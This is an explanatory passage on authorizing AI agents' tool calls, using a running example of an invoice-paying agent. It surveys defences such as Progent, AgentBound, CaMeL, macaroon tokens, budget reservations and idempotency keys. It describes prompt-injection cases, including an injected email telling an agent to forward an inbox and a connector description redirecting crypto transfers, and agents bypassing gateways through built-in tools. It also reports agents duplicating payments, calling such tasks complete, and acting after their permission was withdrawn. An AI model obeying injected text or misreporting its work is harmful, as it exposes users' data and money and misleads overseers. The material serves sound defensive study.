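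Stettler and colleagues, who work for Skilder's maker, tested a simulation of Skilder's authorization layer with invented data. The simulation never let a forbidden call through, which mainly confirms that its code worked. The failures that occurred without limits are more informative, although newer models may resist such requests better.

A further test in the study helps separate the effect of hiding tools from that of refusing calls. Company policy allowed a refund only after the agent had offered two alternatives. With one list of all tools and no check, agents issued refunds too early in 9 of 30 trials. Adding a check that refused early refunds reduced this to zero, although every tool stayed visible, so this rule could be enforced without hiding tools. Skilder with the same check also had no early refunds. Agents with the full list and the check completed 27 of 30 trials correctly,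 compared with 24 for Skilder, whose extra steps some models handled badly.

Skilder has a similar problem to the one with Maya's two roles, because an agent keeps the tools of every role it learns in a conversation. If it learns the preparing role and then the releasing role, it can use the tools of both. To prevent this, the company has to exclude one of them from the roles the agent may learn. Skilder fixes that set of roles at the start of each session.

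### Choosing a plan that needs less

The permissions an agent needs depend on how it does a task. Suppose Maya asks her agent whether a supplier has raised its prices this year. The agent could compare that supplier's twelve purchase orders, or it could export every supplier's purchase orders and send them to an outside analysis service. If both plans would answer her question well enough, the first is better because it exposes much less data.

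Zhou and Zhang express this as a rule for planning. Let g be the goal and Π_q(g) the set of plans that would achieve it to at least quality q. For any plan π, A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs, and G is the set available under the agent's current grant. (This A is a property of a plan, unlike the agent's own set in the intersection rule.) The agent should look for a plan such that

π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

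In other words, the plan has to be good enough, and everything it needs has to lie within the grant. For Maya's question, the sets might be:

- G = {read purchase orders, read invoices, email suppliers}
- A(compare twelve orders) = {read purchase orders}
- A(use the analysis service) = {read purchase orders, export all orders, send data to an outside service}

Only the first plan fits. Trimming permissions after choosing a plan wouldn't have the same result, because the second plan needs all three of its permissions. A system that granted exactly those three would appear to follow least privilege, but it would be granting two permissions the task doesn't require.

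Sometimes an agent can't find an adequate plan within its grant. Zhou and Zhang suggest that it then ask for a specific extension, propose a more modest result or seek clarification. If Maya wanted to compare her supplier's prices with the whole market, for example, the agent could offer to compare them with those of the company's other suppliers or ask for permission to use one outside source.

Several plans may also fit, and the agent should then weigh how much each one exposes against its cost and the effort it requires from the user. One plan might read sensitive files inside the company while another sends less sensitive data outside it, and which is preferable depends on company policy. The agent may also have to explore before it can tell what access each plan needs. Zhou and Zhang propose authorizing a limited exploration first and treating any wider access as a separate request.

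Software can enforce the grant but not the agent's preference for modest plans. If G had included exports and outside services, nothing would have stopped the agent from choosing the more intrusive plan.

### Fixed roles or permissions for each task

A fixed role is easy to review. The head of accounts payable can read its list of tools, ask why each one is there, and check again in six months. The list is the same for every invoice, so a failure is easier to reproduce.

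*MiniCorp* (2026), an experiment with a company made up of AI agents, uses only such standing roles. Each agent keeps one role throughout, which specifies the business data it is responsible for and the types of decision it may propose. But all the agents can see the same business data, and their roles differ only in what they allow an agent to do. Maya's company would also need roles that limit what an agent can read, because one supplier's prices could otherwise reach another.

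The weakness of a fixed role is that it has to cover everything the job might require. Maya's agent sometimes emails suppliers about missing details, so its role includes email. The agent can therefore send email while it reads any invoice, including one that contains a prompt injection.

Permissions set for each task can close that gap. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* describes a gateway that derives a temporary policy from the type of request. To write a summary, an agent might get only tools that read and transform data. To create something, it might get a single tool and need a person to review the draft. The policy can also limit dates, resources and exports. Maya's agent would have no access to email or payments while it matched an invoice to its purchase order.

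Nobody can review all these policies in advance, though. If the agent handled ten invoices a day, with separate policies for matching and paying each one, it would work under about 5,000 policies in a year of 250 working days. The company could review only the method that produces them. If that method used the text of a supplier's email, the supplier could influence which tools the agent receives. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Conseca, that avoids this by deriving its policies only from sources the company has designated as trusted.

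Maya's company can use both. In the intent-governed design, people approve a fixed set of tools for the agent's role, and software then applies a task policy that can only remove tools from that set. If the gateway misclassifies a summary request as a payment request, the agent may get a payment tool it doesn't need, but only one that its role already allows.

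## How a single tool call is checked

Roles and task policies limit which tools an agent may use. When the agent calls one of those tools, software still has to check whether that call is allowed.

### From request to decision

Suppose Maya's agent asks to pay the 3,200-euro invoice. The software that checks the call needs to know who is calling, which tool they want, what inputs they have filled in and what the circumstances are:

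- **Caller:** the invoice agent, acting for Maya
- **Tool:** `create_payment`
- **Arguments:** supplier S-1042, invoice 7731, 3,200 euros
- **Context:** invoice 7731 is unpaid, and the agent has paid out 9,000 euros today

*Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions, has software run the checks in a fixed order. It first confirms the caller's identity, then checks that the agent holds a valid token for this kind of action, and finally compares the action with current policy. The pattern comes from Kubernetes, a system for running programs on groups of computers, where every request goes through a series of checks before it can change anything.

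The policy for Maya's agent might look like this in simplified form:

```text
forbid  create_payment        when the invoice is already paid
allow   create_payment        when the supplier is approved
                              and amount <= 5000
                              and paid_today + amount <= 20000
ask     change_bank_details   always
refuse  everything else
```

The payment of 3,200 euros passes, since it would bring the day's total to 12,200 euros. A payment of 6,200 euros doesn't match the "allow" rule, so the last line blocks it. A change of bank details goes to a person. The last line matters because without it, the agent could use any tool the company forgot to mention.

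### Deciding and enforcing

A decision point compares the request with the policy and returns yes, no or "ask a person". An enforcement point then stops the call or lets it through. One program can do both jobs, but a company with four connectors may prefer a single decision point so that it maintains only one set of rules.

Separating decision from enforcement creates a new way to fail, because the enforcement point may not act on the decision. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that by default only decides whether to allow a call before it runs, and relies on the agent's software to obey. The gateway sends each refusal as a protocol error so that the software can't mistake it for a tool's result. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards permitted calls itself and adds the service's secret key only after authorizing them. The gateway can enforce its own decisions in this mode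 because the agent doesn't have the key.

*Agent Control Protocol* handles the same problem with a single-use token that proves a call passed the check. If Maya's payments service rejected every call without that proof, an agent that skipped the check could not use the service.

The system also has to make sure that the call it runs is the one it approved. A policy may approve a payment to "S-1042", but the money goes to whatever bank account that name refers to when the payment runs, which could differ from the account it referred to at approval. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called ZTAC that looks up the object behind a name before deciding whether to allow an operation, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object.

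The company also has to decide what happens when the decision point doesn't respond. For payments, the enforcement point should block the call, even if that means invoices are paid late during an outage.

### Where to put the check

Surapani and colleagues list six possible places for an enforcement point. For Maya's company, they come down to four main choices.

| Place | What it can see | What it often can't see | How a call can miss it |
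|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The conversation, the plan, earlier calls and the new call's arguments | The current state of the company's accounts | The agent uses a tool that the software doesn't route through the check |
| Gateway | The token, tool and arguments of calls to many connectors | Maya's request and the text that prompted the call | The agent uses a built-in tool or a server on the same computer |
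| Connector | The arguments and the operation it is about to run | Calls to other connectors | The agent reaches the service through a browser or another connector |
| The service itself | The real records, balances and accounts | Everyone behind the call except the credential's holder | The call arrives under an identity with wider limits |

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off that applies to all these places. A check close to the model has more information about the task but less power to stop a call, while a check close to the resource is hard to avoid but has little information about why the agent is calling.

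Kodathala tested two agent programs that kept their own shell, file and web tools, and found that the model performed the sensitive action with a built-in tool and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala proposes three remedies. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's settings and raises an error if overlapping built-in tools are still on. A stronger one puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest keeps every secret key at the gateway, so a call that bypasses the gateway reaches the service without a key.

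Surapani and colleagues recommend checking calls in several places because each has different information. In Maya's company, the agent software could hide irrelevant tools, the gateway could check the agent's role, and the payments connector could compare the bank account with the approved one. The payment system could keep the running total. A sandbox would also protect the computer. It can stop an agent from deleting files, but it can't check whether Maya wanted a particular email sent.

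### Rules on arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a check between the agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a named tool and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum number, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. Progent applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule can also specify whether, after a refusal, the agent stops, the user decides, or the model gets an explanation and tries something else.

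Nobody could write such rules by hand for every task, so a language model writes them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary to Slack, so the model expands the policy. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the model narrows the policy to allow Slack messages only to that account. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent finishes the user's task.

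The model that revises the policy may read the same malicious email, so Progent checks each revision with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions fits inside another. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed, the change takes effect. If it allows any new call, the change needs approval. This check doesn't correct a first policy that was too broad.

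Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with injected attacks, and on the Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten other scenarios. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. They approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user.

| Test | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
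|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, policy fixed at the start | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, policy updated, every expansion approved | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, a careful person reviews the first policy and expansions | 39.9% | 0% |
| ASB, policy written by the model | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| ASB, rules improved by hand | 70.3% | 0% |

Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had fairly few to look at. Shi and colleagues don't report the delay, which would include the extra model calls that write and revise the policies.

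The researchers left two AgentDojo attacks out of the results because rules of this kind can't stop them. Both steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, and the user's task permits booking a hotel. For Maya, the equivalent would be a misleading but well-formed invoice from an approved supplier. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones.

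Progent also lets a company add permanent rules that take priority over the task policy. The task policy can't narrow what a permanent "allow" rule permits. Maya's company would therefore do better to write its fixed limits as prohibitions, such as forbidding payments above 5,000 euros, and use the task policy to grant what each job needs.

### Confining the connector

A rule on arguments relies on the tool doing what its name suggests. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) deals with connectors that may do something else. Each MCP server comes with a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user narrows these to particular folders and web addresses. AgentBound then runs the server, with no changes to its code, in a container, an isolated environment that blocks all other access.

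The researchers had a model write the manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the developers. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on only 21 verdicts, 17 accepting the manifest and four rejecting it, because 74% of the developers didn't answer. The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated ones matched them on 96.5% of the individual entries.

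A further test of AgentBound used 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped all the attacks in eight of them, some in a ninth, and none in the other five. It blocked a maps server that secretly switched to an attacker's web address, because the container allowed only the real address. It missed a clock server whose description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to an attacker. The transfer still went through a permitted connector to a permitted service, with only the recipient changed.

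So AgentBound would keep a malicious payments connector from copying Maya's files, but it wouldn't detect a false account number in a payment. Progent's rules could catch the false number but not hidden actions the connector takes after accepting a call that looks harmless, so a company could reasonably use both.

The container added 0.29 to 0.6 milliseconds to each operation and roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup time, which is small compared with the seconds a model can take to respond. Bühler and colleagues didn't measure how many ordinary tasks agents still completed inside the container.

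### Checking the caller as well as the call

Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, runs on a machine the agent has no credentials for, so a compromised agent can't rewrite its own rules. The gateway first checks whether the caller's role may use the tool, then checks arguments such as file paths, web addresses and recipients, and finally limits how often the caller may use it.

Unusually, the gateway also uses cryptographic signatures to identify the caller. Each user's messages are signed with that person's key, and each tool call must refer to the latest verified message. If someone in a shared channel writes "the owner has approved this", the claim has no effect because the gateway relies on the signature, not the text.

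In the main test, 15 models faced up to eight attacks from people who weren't entitled to what they asked for. The models that faced all eight refused between 38% and 100% of them. With the gateway, none of the attacks succeeded. Kodathala concedes that this follows from the setup, since the policy denied those tools to everyone but the owner. Still, the result shows that a company wouldn't have to depend on its choice of model to stop such attacks.

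The second test is more useful for judging drawbacks. Kodathala ran AgentDojo's banking tasks with two 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and added a rule that money could go only to known payees. The test had 20 task-attack pairs for each model and condition.

| Model | Attack success, without and with the gateway | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
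| Fable 5 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% | 60% → 40% |

The gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but no attack had succeeded without it either. It also stopped a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which explains the lost tasks. Maya's company would have the same problem with every new supplier, and might send such payments to a person instead of refusing them. The signatures didn't help in this test because an injected instruction that reaches Maya's agent while it works for her arrives under her identity.

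Progent's figures are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The same kind of attack often worked against GPT-4o but usually fails against newer models. For a company with a current model, a check is mainly useful for limiting what the few successful attacks can do.

The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide, excluding the time needed to reach another machine. Kodathala cites a median of 53 milliseconds for another system that looks up its policy in the cloud.

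### Permissions on what the call touches

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to data rather than to tools, so a company doesn't have to rewrite a rule when another tool reaches the same data. A permission might allow an agent to read the calendar for June 2026, however the agent accesses it. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the calendar application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the ones the user has granted and runs the call only if none remain.

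The same permission also works in a browser. Before the agent gets a web page, AC4A hides the parts it may not see or use. In a flight-booking demonstration with Outlook and Expedia, an agent with permission to read the June calendar could see that month, but not July or the button for saving an event. This could narrow the gap in control when an agent uses Maya's browser instead of its connectors.

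The weak point is the function that translates calls into permissions. If it lists only January for a call that also reads half of February, AC4A will let the agent see both. Web pages need a similar map, which can stop working when the site's design changes. AC4A also can't yet compare amounts, so a purchase under 200 dollars would need its own category, and AC4A would be a poor way to enforce Maya's payment limits. Sharma and Grossman only demonstrate the system and give no figures for attack success, completed tasks or delay.

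### Tracking where data came from

An email can pass all these checks and still send supplier B's prices to supplier A, because supplier A is an approved recipient. To catch this, the software has to track where the text came from.

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent works. A confidentiality label specifies who may receive the data, and an integrity label indicates how far to trust it. If the agent copies a price from supplier B's purchase order into a draft email, the draft inherits the order's label. When the agent tries to send the draft to supplier A, the check compares the label with the recipient and blocks the email. An email that used nothing from the order would still go out, so label checks are more precise than blocking all mail once the agent has opened a sensitive file.

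CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading. Say Maya asks the agent to tell supplier A what is missing from its invoice. The planning part works from her request alone and writes the steps: read the invoice, list the missing details, and email the list to the supplier's registered address. Another part reads the invoice. Text in the invoice can affect the list, but it can't add a step or change the recipient. A special interpreter runs the plan, tracks which sources each value depends on, and applies the policy at each tool call. Fides (Costa et al., 2025) instead keeps the agent's ordinary cycle of reading and acting, and carries confidentiality and integrity labels through it.

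Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes it complete fewer tasks, and that Fides needs somebody to label the data sources beforehand. A fixed plan also suits some tasks better than others. Maya's agent can plan how to match an invoice in advance, but it can't easily plan an investigation whose next step depends on what the last document said.

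Zhou and Zhang describe several later systems that extend the idea. SPIDES labels the parts of a web page and checks what a browser agent types and clicks. Multi-CaMeL sends trusted instructions and tool data between agents through separate channels, so that an agent doesn't treat data from another agent as instructions. GAAP keeps a history of disclosures across tasks. Prudentia and APPA try to reduce the amount of blocked work. Prudentia gives the planner the policies and labels in advance, and APPA lets an agent continue in an isolated branch after a refusal.

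Labels don't show who has the right to make a decision, so the software still has to check that an answer came from someone entitled to give it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. A one-word answer leaves little room for an injected instruction, but a "yes" is enough to send a confidential report outside the company.

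### When a correct check allows the wrong message

A restriction can also disappear between the policy and the check. Suppose Maya approves one email to supplier A summarizing open invoices, and the company's policy correctly records the text and the recipient. The authorization server then issues a token for sending the email, but the only suitable scope it has is "send mail", which doesn't restrict the text or the recipient.

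The mail server correctly finds the token valid, but the token no longer contains Maya's two restrictions:

| Message | Allowed by Maya's rule? | Allowed by the token? |
|---|---|---|
| The summary to supplier A | Yes | Yes |
| The summary to supplier B | No | Yes |
| Supplier B's prices to supplier A | No | Yes |

No component has made an error by its own rules, and testing the mail server's token check more thoroughly wouldn't reveal the problem.

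Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this arrangement breaks: every effect the controls allow must be one that the approved policy allows. In symbols:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects it permits. M(P) is what the company puts in place to carry out the policy, here the token and the mail server's check. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls would allow. The controls work on addresses and message text, but the policy is written in terms of suppliers and summaries, so α translates the effects into the policy's terms.

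For Maya's email, ⟦P⟧ has a single member, the summary to supplier A. The left side contains every message the agent could send with the token, to anyone, so it isn't a subset of the right side. The condition therefore fails even if the agent never sends a wrong message.

The company can fix this by adding the missing restrictions to the mail server's check or by enforcing them earlier. A gateway could compare each message's recipient and text with the approved email and block any message that differs, provided that the agent has no other way to reach the mail server. The left side would then contain only the permitted message.

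A mail server that refused every email would satisfy the condition but be useless, so a company also has to test whether permitted work gets through. The condition also doesn't show that P was what Maya wanted. If she picked the wrong supplier when she approved the email, it would go to the wrong supplier even with perfect enforcement.

The translation α can also be wrong. An address at supplier A might be a mailing list that includes an outside consultant. If α treats that address only as "supplier A", the condition appears to hold even though the summary reaches someone Maya never approved. Zhou and Zhang say that software can verify the condition when the policy and the tools' effects are written in a sufficiently simple formal language, the translation never leaves out a possible effect, and the tools can't act through unchecked channels. Meeting the last two requirements depends on knowing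 what each tool does.

### Describing a tool's effects

Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts to supply that knowledge. An effect contract lists what an operation may read, what data it may send and to whom, and what it may change elsewhere. One for the mail tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "send_email",
  "reads": ["files named in attachments"],
  "sends": ["subject", "body", "attachments"],
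  "recipients": ["to", "cc", "bcc"],
  "changes": ["saves a copy in the Sent folder"]
}
```

Before a call runs, the enforcement point would fill in the actual values and check the result against Maya's rule. Based on the contract, it would also check the `bcc` field, which a hastily written rule about `to` might not cover.

An incomplete contract can be worse than a vague one. Suppose the mail provider starts sending every message to an outside company that analyses customer relations. The tool's name and inputs stay the same, and the contract still lists three kinds of recipient. The check finds only supplier A and approves the email, which then also goes to the outside company. If the contract instead lists too much, for example by saying that the tool might contact any address on the internet, a strict policy will refuse the summary as well.

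Keeping contracts accurate requires evidence from several sources. Zhou and Zhang suggest analysing the tool's code, recording what it does when it runs, and using the developer's description for services that outsiders cannot inspect. They would label any effects that are uncertain and compare versions to find new effects. For a remote service, though, the company may not learn of a change until after it has sent the data.

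Bühler and colleagues' experiment suggests that most errors would be omissions. Of the 29 entries on which generated and handwritten manifests disagreed, 23 were kinds of access that the generated manifest had left out. In AgentBound, such an omission usually does little harm, because the container blocks whatever the manifest doesn't list and the connector stops working. If an effect contract only informs a check, nothing blocks the effects it omits. Maya's company could run its own connectors in containers that enforce their contracts, so that a forgotten recipient causes a failed call instead of a leak. It can't do that for what happens inside a supplier's service after a message arrives.

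## How permissions change while the agent works

Suppose Maya's agent receives a payments token at 9:00 that is valid for an hour. At 9:40 the token still works, but a helper may have spent the rest of the day's limit, an earlier attempt to pay the same invoice may have gone through, or the company may have withdrawn the grant. Zhou and Zhang give these as three reasons why an action may no longer be allowed even though the credential is valid. The token records what the authorization server decided at 9:00, but the agent's permission state also depends on what has happened since.

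A task can also end before its token expires. If Maya asks the agent to pay three invoices, its authority to pay should end once the third is paid, even if the token is valid for another twenty minutes. Surapani and colleagues call this problem authorization decay, where authority that was right at the start becomes stale or excessive as the work goes on. Shortening the token's lifetime helps only partly, because nobody knows beforehand how long a task will take, and a token that expires too early interrupts it.

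### Passing less authority to a helper

The invoice agent may pay any approved supplier up to 5,000 euros. If it starts a helper to pay one invoice for 3,200 euros, the helper needs only a small part of that authority. The agent could ask the authorization server for a narrower token each time. If its token is a macaroon, which lets the holder add conditions but not remove them, the agent can make the narrower token itself.

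The payments service creates the first macaroon with a secret key, K, that it never shares. It uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. The agent then adds two conditions, using each code as the key for the next:

```text
s0 = HMAC(K,  "invoice agent: create payments")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "supplier = S-1042")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 3200")
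```

The helper receives the three lines of text and the last code, s2. When it requests a payment, the service starts from K, recalculates the codes and compares the result with s2. It also checks that the payment meets every condition. To remove the limit on the amount, the helper would need s1, which it can't calculate from s2. It could add a condition such as "amount <= 10000", but the limit of 3,200 euros would still apply.

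A condition works only if the service enforcing it can check it. The payments service can compare an amount with 3,200, but it has nothing to compare for a condition such as "only for resolving Maya's query". The agent may also choose conditions that are too loose. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, CAPMAS, that selects the permissions for a task by meaning and then passes them on in macaroons. The cryptography prevents a helper from widening its permissions, but it can't correct permissions that were poorly chosen at the start.

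When one service calls another, information about who asked for the work and why can be lost. Transaction tokens carry that information through the chain of calls. NIST mentions them as a possible way to make sure that authority narrows each time one party delegates to another. The version for agents is still a draft.

Without such a record, part of the original request can get lost at any step. Say Maya asks why invoice 7731 is higher than its purchase order and tells the agent not to contact the supplier yet. The agent tells its helper to "resolve the difference on invoice 7731", and the helper emails the supplier. Its mail token is valid, so the mail server sends the message. Surapani and colleagues describe such an action as authenticated but detached from the original authorization. The agent dropped Maya's restriction when it summarized her request, so the restriction has to reach the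 mail server's permission check separately, for instance as a condition in the helper's token that lets the helper read mail but not send it.

### Two helpers and one daily limit

The agent might start two helpers and tell each to stay within the limit of 20,000 euros. If each helper counts only its own payments, together they can pay 40,000 euros without either breaking the rule it was checking. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. Checking more often doesn't help, because no agent can see the total.

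Narrower tokens don't keep helpers within a shared spending limit either. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that two helpers can hold equally narrow tokens when only one more payment fits within the limit. One proposed design, the Agent Identity Protocol, puts a spending ceiling in each token, but other software has to add up the spending across all tokens.

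A shared total is necessary, but two helpers can still read it at the same moment. If the company has paid out 16,000 euros today, both may ask whether another 4,000 would fit, receive a yes, and pay. The day's total would then be 24,000. To prevent this, the system has to check the limit and reserve the money in one indivisible step. A simplified database command for this might be:

```sql
UPDATE daily_limit
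SET reserved = reserved + 4000
WHERE paid + reserved + 4000 <= 20000;
```

The database adds the 4,000 euros only if the condition holds, and it doesn't let a second command change the same record until the first has finished. The first helper's command succeeds and brings the total to 20,000. The second helper's command changes nothing, so its payment doesn't go ahead. When a payment completes, the system moves its amount from "reserved" to "paid".

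The company could instead divide the limit in advance and give each helper 10,000 euros. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, subtracts a helper's allowance from the main agent's budget so that the two can't spend the same money. But an early version accepted negative allowances, so giving one to a helper increased the main agent's budget.

Fixed shares are also inflexible, since one helper can't use what another has left over. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overspending, includes a test that split a budget of 60 units equally among three helpers. Each helper had to reserve 31 units before calling a model but had only 20, so the system refused all three. With a common budget of 60, one of them could have gone ahead immediately.

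### When a reserved payment gets no reply

Dividing the limit doesn't by itself prevent overspending when replies get lost. Zhu and Wang describe a sequence that, applied to Maya's company, goes like this:

1. Each helper has a share of 10,000 euros, and helper B spends all of its share.
2. Helper A submits payments worth 10,000 euros but receives no reply.
3. The main agent assumes that A has failed and gives A's share to B.
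4. B pays out another 10,000 euros.
5. A's original payments go through, which brings the total to 30,000 euros.

The error is in the third step. A missing reply doesn't show that a payment failed, so A's share should have stayed unavailable. Zhu and Wang propose a record in which every euro of the original limit is always in exactly one category:

issued = available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited

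Money in transit is moving from one agent's budget to another's. Reserved money is set aside for a payment that the agent hasn't sent. Money is quarantined when the agent has sent the payment but doesn't know the outcome, and committed when the payment is complete. If nobody can establish the outcome, the money is forfeited and no agent may use it again. After the second step above, 10,000 euros are committed and 10,000 are quarantined, which leaves nothing for B. The quarantined money becomes available again only if there is reliable evidence that the payments didn't and won't happen.

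The drawback is that a slow answer from the bank can block half a day's payments. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, handles computing resources in a similar way. When it has no better measurement, it counts an uncertain operation as having used its maximum.

Zhu and Wang also prove that a helper that loses contact with the others can safely spend only money already set aside for it. Otherwise, two helpers might both spend the same unallocated 5,000 euros. They checked their design with small formal models and a two-process prototype that they crashed on purpose, and the budget held in all the cases they tested. They didn't try it with live language models or in a real company.

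### Why a second attempt can pay twice

After a payment request times out, the agent has to decide whether to try again. It can't tell from the timeout whether the request never arrived, the request is still on its way, or the payment went through and the reply got lost.

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across every attempt at one operation. If the payments service receives a second request with the same key and details, it returns the first result and doesn't pay again.

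*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 simulated runs with services such as billing and mail. When a payment or other action had gone through but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the same models created duplicates in 56% of runs.

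Li then compared the services' ordinary rules, under which only a few actions accepted a key, with rules under which every action that needed a key accepted one. The figures below show how often four of the models caused a duplicate.

| What happened to the first request | Keys on a few actions | Keys on every action |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| It succeeded, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
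| It was still on its way after the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch succeeded before the timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

Waiting longer before checking does not reliably prevent duplicates when nobody knows how long a request can take. Agents that waited two minutes avoided nearly all duplicates when the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, but when delays ran up to two hours, even waiting an hour left duplicates in 16% of runs. Li shows that no amount of checking solves this, because a late request looks the same as a lost one until it takes effect. An agent that eventually retries a lost request will therefore also retry some late ones.

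In Li's simulation, which copies common industry practice, the billing service already accepted keys for new charges, but the mail service didn't accept any keys. Maya's company should therefore check each connector separately. It also shouldn't expect the agent to report duplicated actions, since agents described the task as complete in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

### How a new plan defeats the identifier

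An ordinary program repeats a failed request exactly, but an agent may try another way to reach its goal. Zhou and Zhang warn that it might change the inputs, split the request or switch tools, and the new attempt would lack the original identifier. If a payment of 3,200 euros times out, the agent might send two payments of 1,600 euros with new identifiers, which the payments service would treat as new operations.

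In Li's results, none of the 432 retries in which agents reused the original key for a late request created a duplicate. Of the 56 retries where the first attempt had no key, 68% created duplicates, as did both retries that used a new key. Li suggests that the software around the model should fix one key for each intended action and replace any new key the model supplies. Maya's company could derive the key from the invoice number, so that the model never has to choose one.

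Single-use tokens don't stop an agent from repeating an action, because the agent can ask for another token. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran 10,152 trials in which the outcome of an action was uncertain, and in 39.8% of them the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation and 46% after a timeout. A system that tracked only whether tokens had been used issued a new one for every repeated request.

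The paper's own system, CapLease, keeps a record of what the user confirmed. When Maya confirms a payment, CapLease creates one record for that payment and confirmation. If the agent asks again, CapLease returns the existing record instead of granting a new permission. Before the payment runs, CapLease changes the record from "issued" to "prepared" and creates a stable key in one indivisible step. It marks the record "committed" once the payments service returns a receipt with that key. If the receipt never arrives, CapLease tries again with the same key.

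CapLease prevented all the repeats in the researchers' tests, and so did an ordinary server that kept the same records. The protection therefore comes from the lasting record, not from a special kind of token. Progent, which checks each call's arguments against rules, let every tested repeat through because a repeated payment meets the same rules as the first.

To recognize a repeat, CapLease has to detect when two differently worded calls would have the same effect. Translating calls into a standard form reduced the share of equivalent calls that escaped detection from 13.9% to 0.9%. Two payments of 1,600 euros are harder to catch because neither is equivalent to the original. Only a limit on the total paid for the invoice would catch them. CapLease also depends on the service to honour the key, and duplicates occurred again in a test with a service that ignored it.

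### Withdrawing permission during a task

Suppose the company withdraws the agent's grant at 14:00. How much this stops depends on how far each action has got.

| State at 14:00 | What the withdrawal can stop | What it can't settle or undo |
|---|---|---|
| Not started: a payment is only in the agent's plan | The payment, if software checks the grant again before it runs | Nothing has happened yet |
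| Submitted: the bank has the payment order but hasn't carried it out | Further orders | The order stands unless the bank can cancel it |
| Outcome unknown: a payment request has timed out | A new attempt | The first payment may already have gone through |
| Delivered: a supplier has received an email | Further emails | The supplier still has the information |

Even an action that hasn't started will go ahead if the last check took place too early. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found 17 security advisories about weaknesses of this kind in three agent products. The weaknesses have since been fixed. In 12 cases, the approval had never covered the action the agent carried out. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts it was based on had changed.

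Santos-Grueiro also tested whether five models would notice that they had lost permission. When told in time, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all the forbidden actions, and the other two avoided fewer. Without notice, all five mostly completed the task anyway, even when they could have looked up the change. The company therefore can't rely on the agent to discover that its permission has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service check the current grant and carry out the action in one indivisible step.

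Once the agent has submitted a payment, cancelling its token doesn't cancel the payment. In the AID-Guard system (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026), a payment doesn't go out if the token is cancelled before the system records the submission. If the token is cancelled afterwards, the system blocks new actions but continues to track the payment already submitted.

When a payment's outcome is unknown, withdrawing permission is not enough. AID-Guard keeps the amount reserved and refuses to authorize a replacement until the provider confirms that the payment did not go through and that it will reject the original request if it arrives late. The provider must be able to identify the request, cancel it permanently, report its final state and keep that report long enough. If it can't do all this, the amount stays reserved and the agent can't automatically try again.

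Tong and colleagues tried the method with the test version of Stripe, a payments company. In 30 trials, they cancelled an existing payment, verified that Stripe rejected later attempts to complete it, and then made one replacement payment. In another 30, they sent a cancellation and a payment confirmation at the same moment. The cancellation took effect first every time, so those trials didn't show how the system behaves when the payment goes through first.

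This protection also made the agents less useful. When AID-Guard allowed only the exact actions listed in advance, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by 35 to 44 percentage points. A looser version let them finish more tasks without any unsafe action in the tests. The strict version might suit Maya's company better for changes to bank details, which are rare and easy to specify, than for everyday work with documents.

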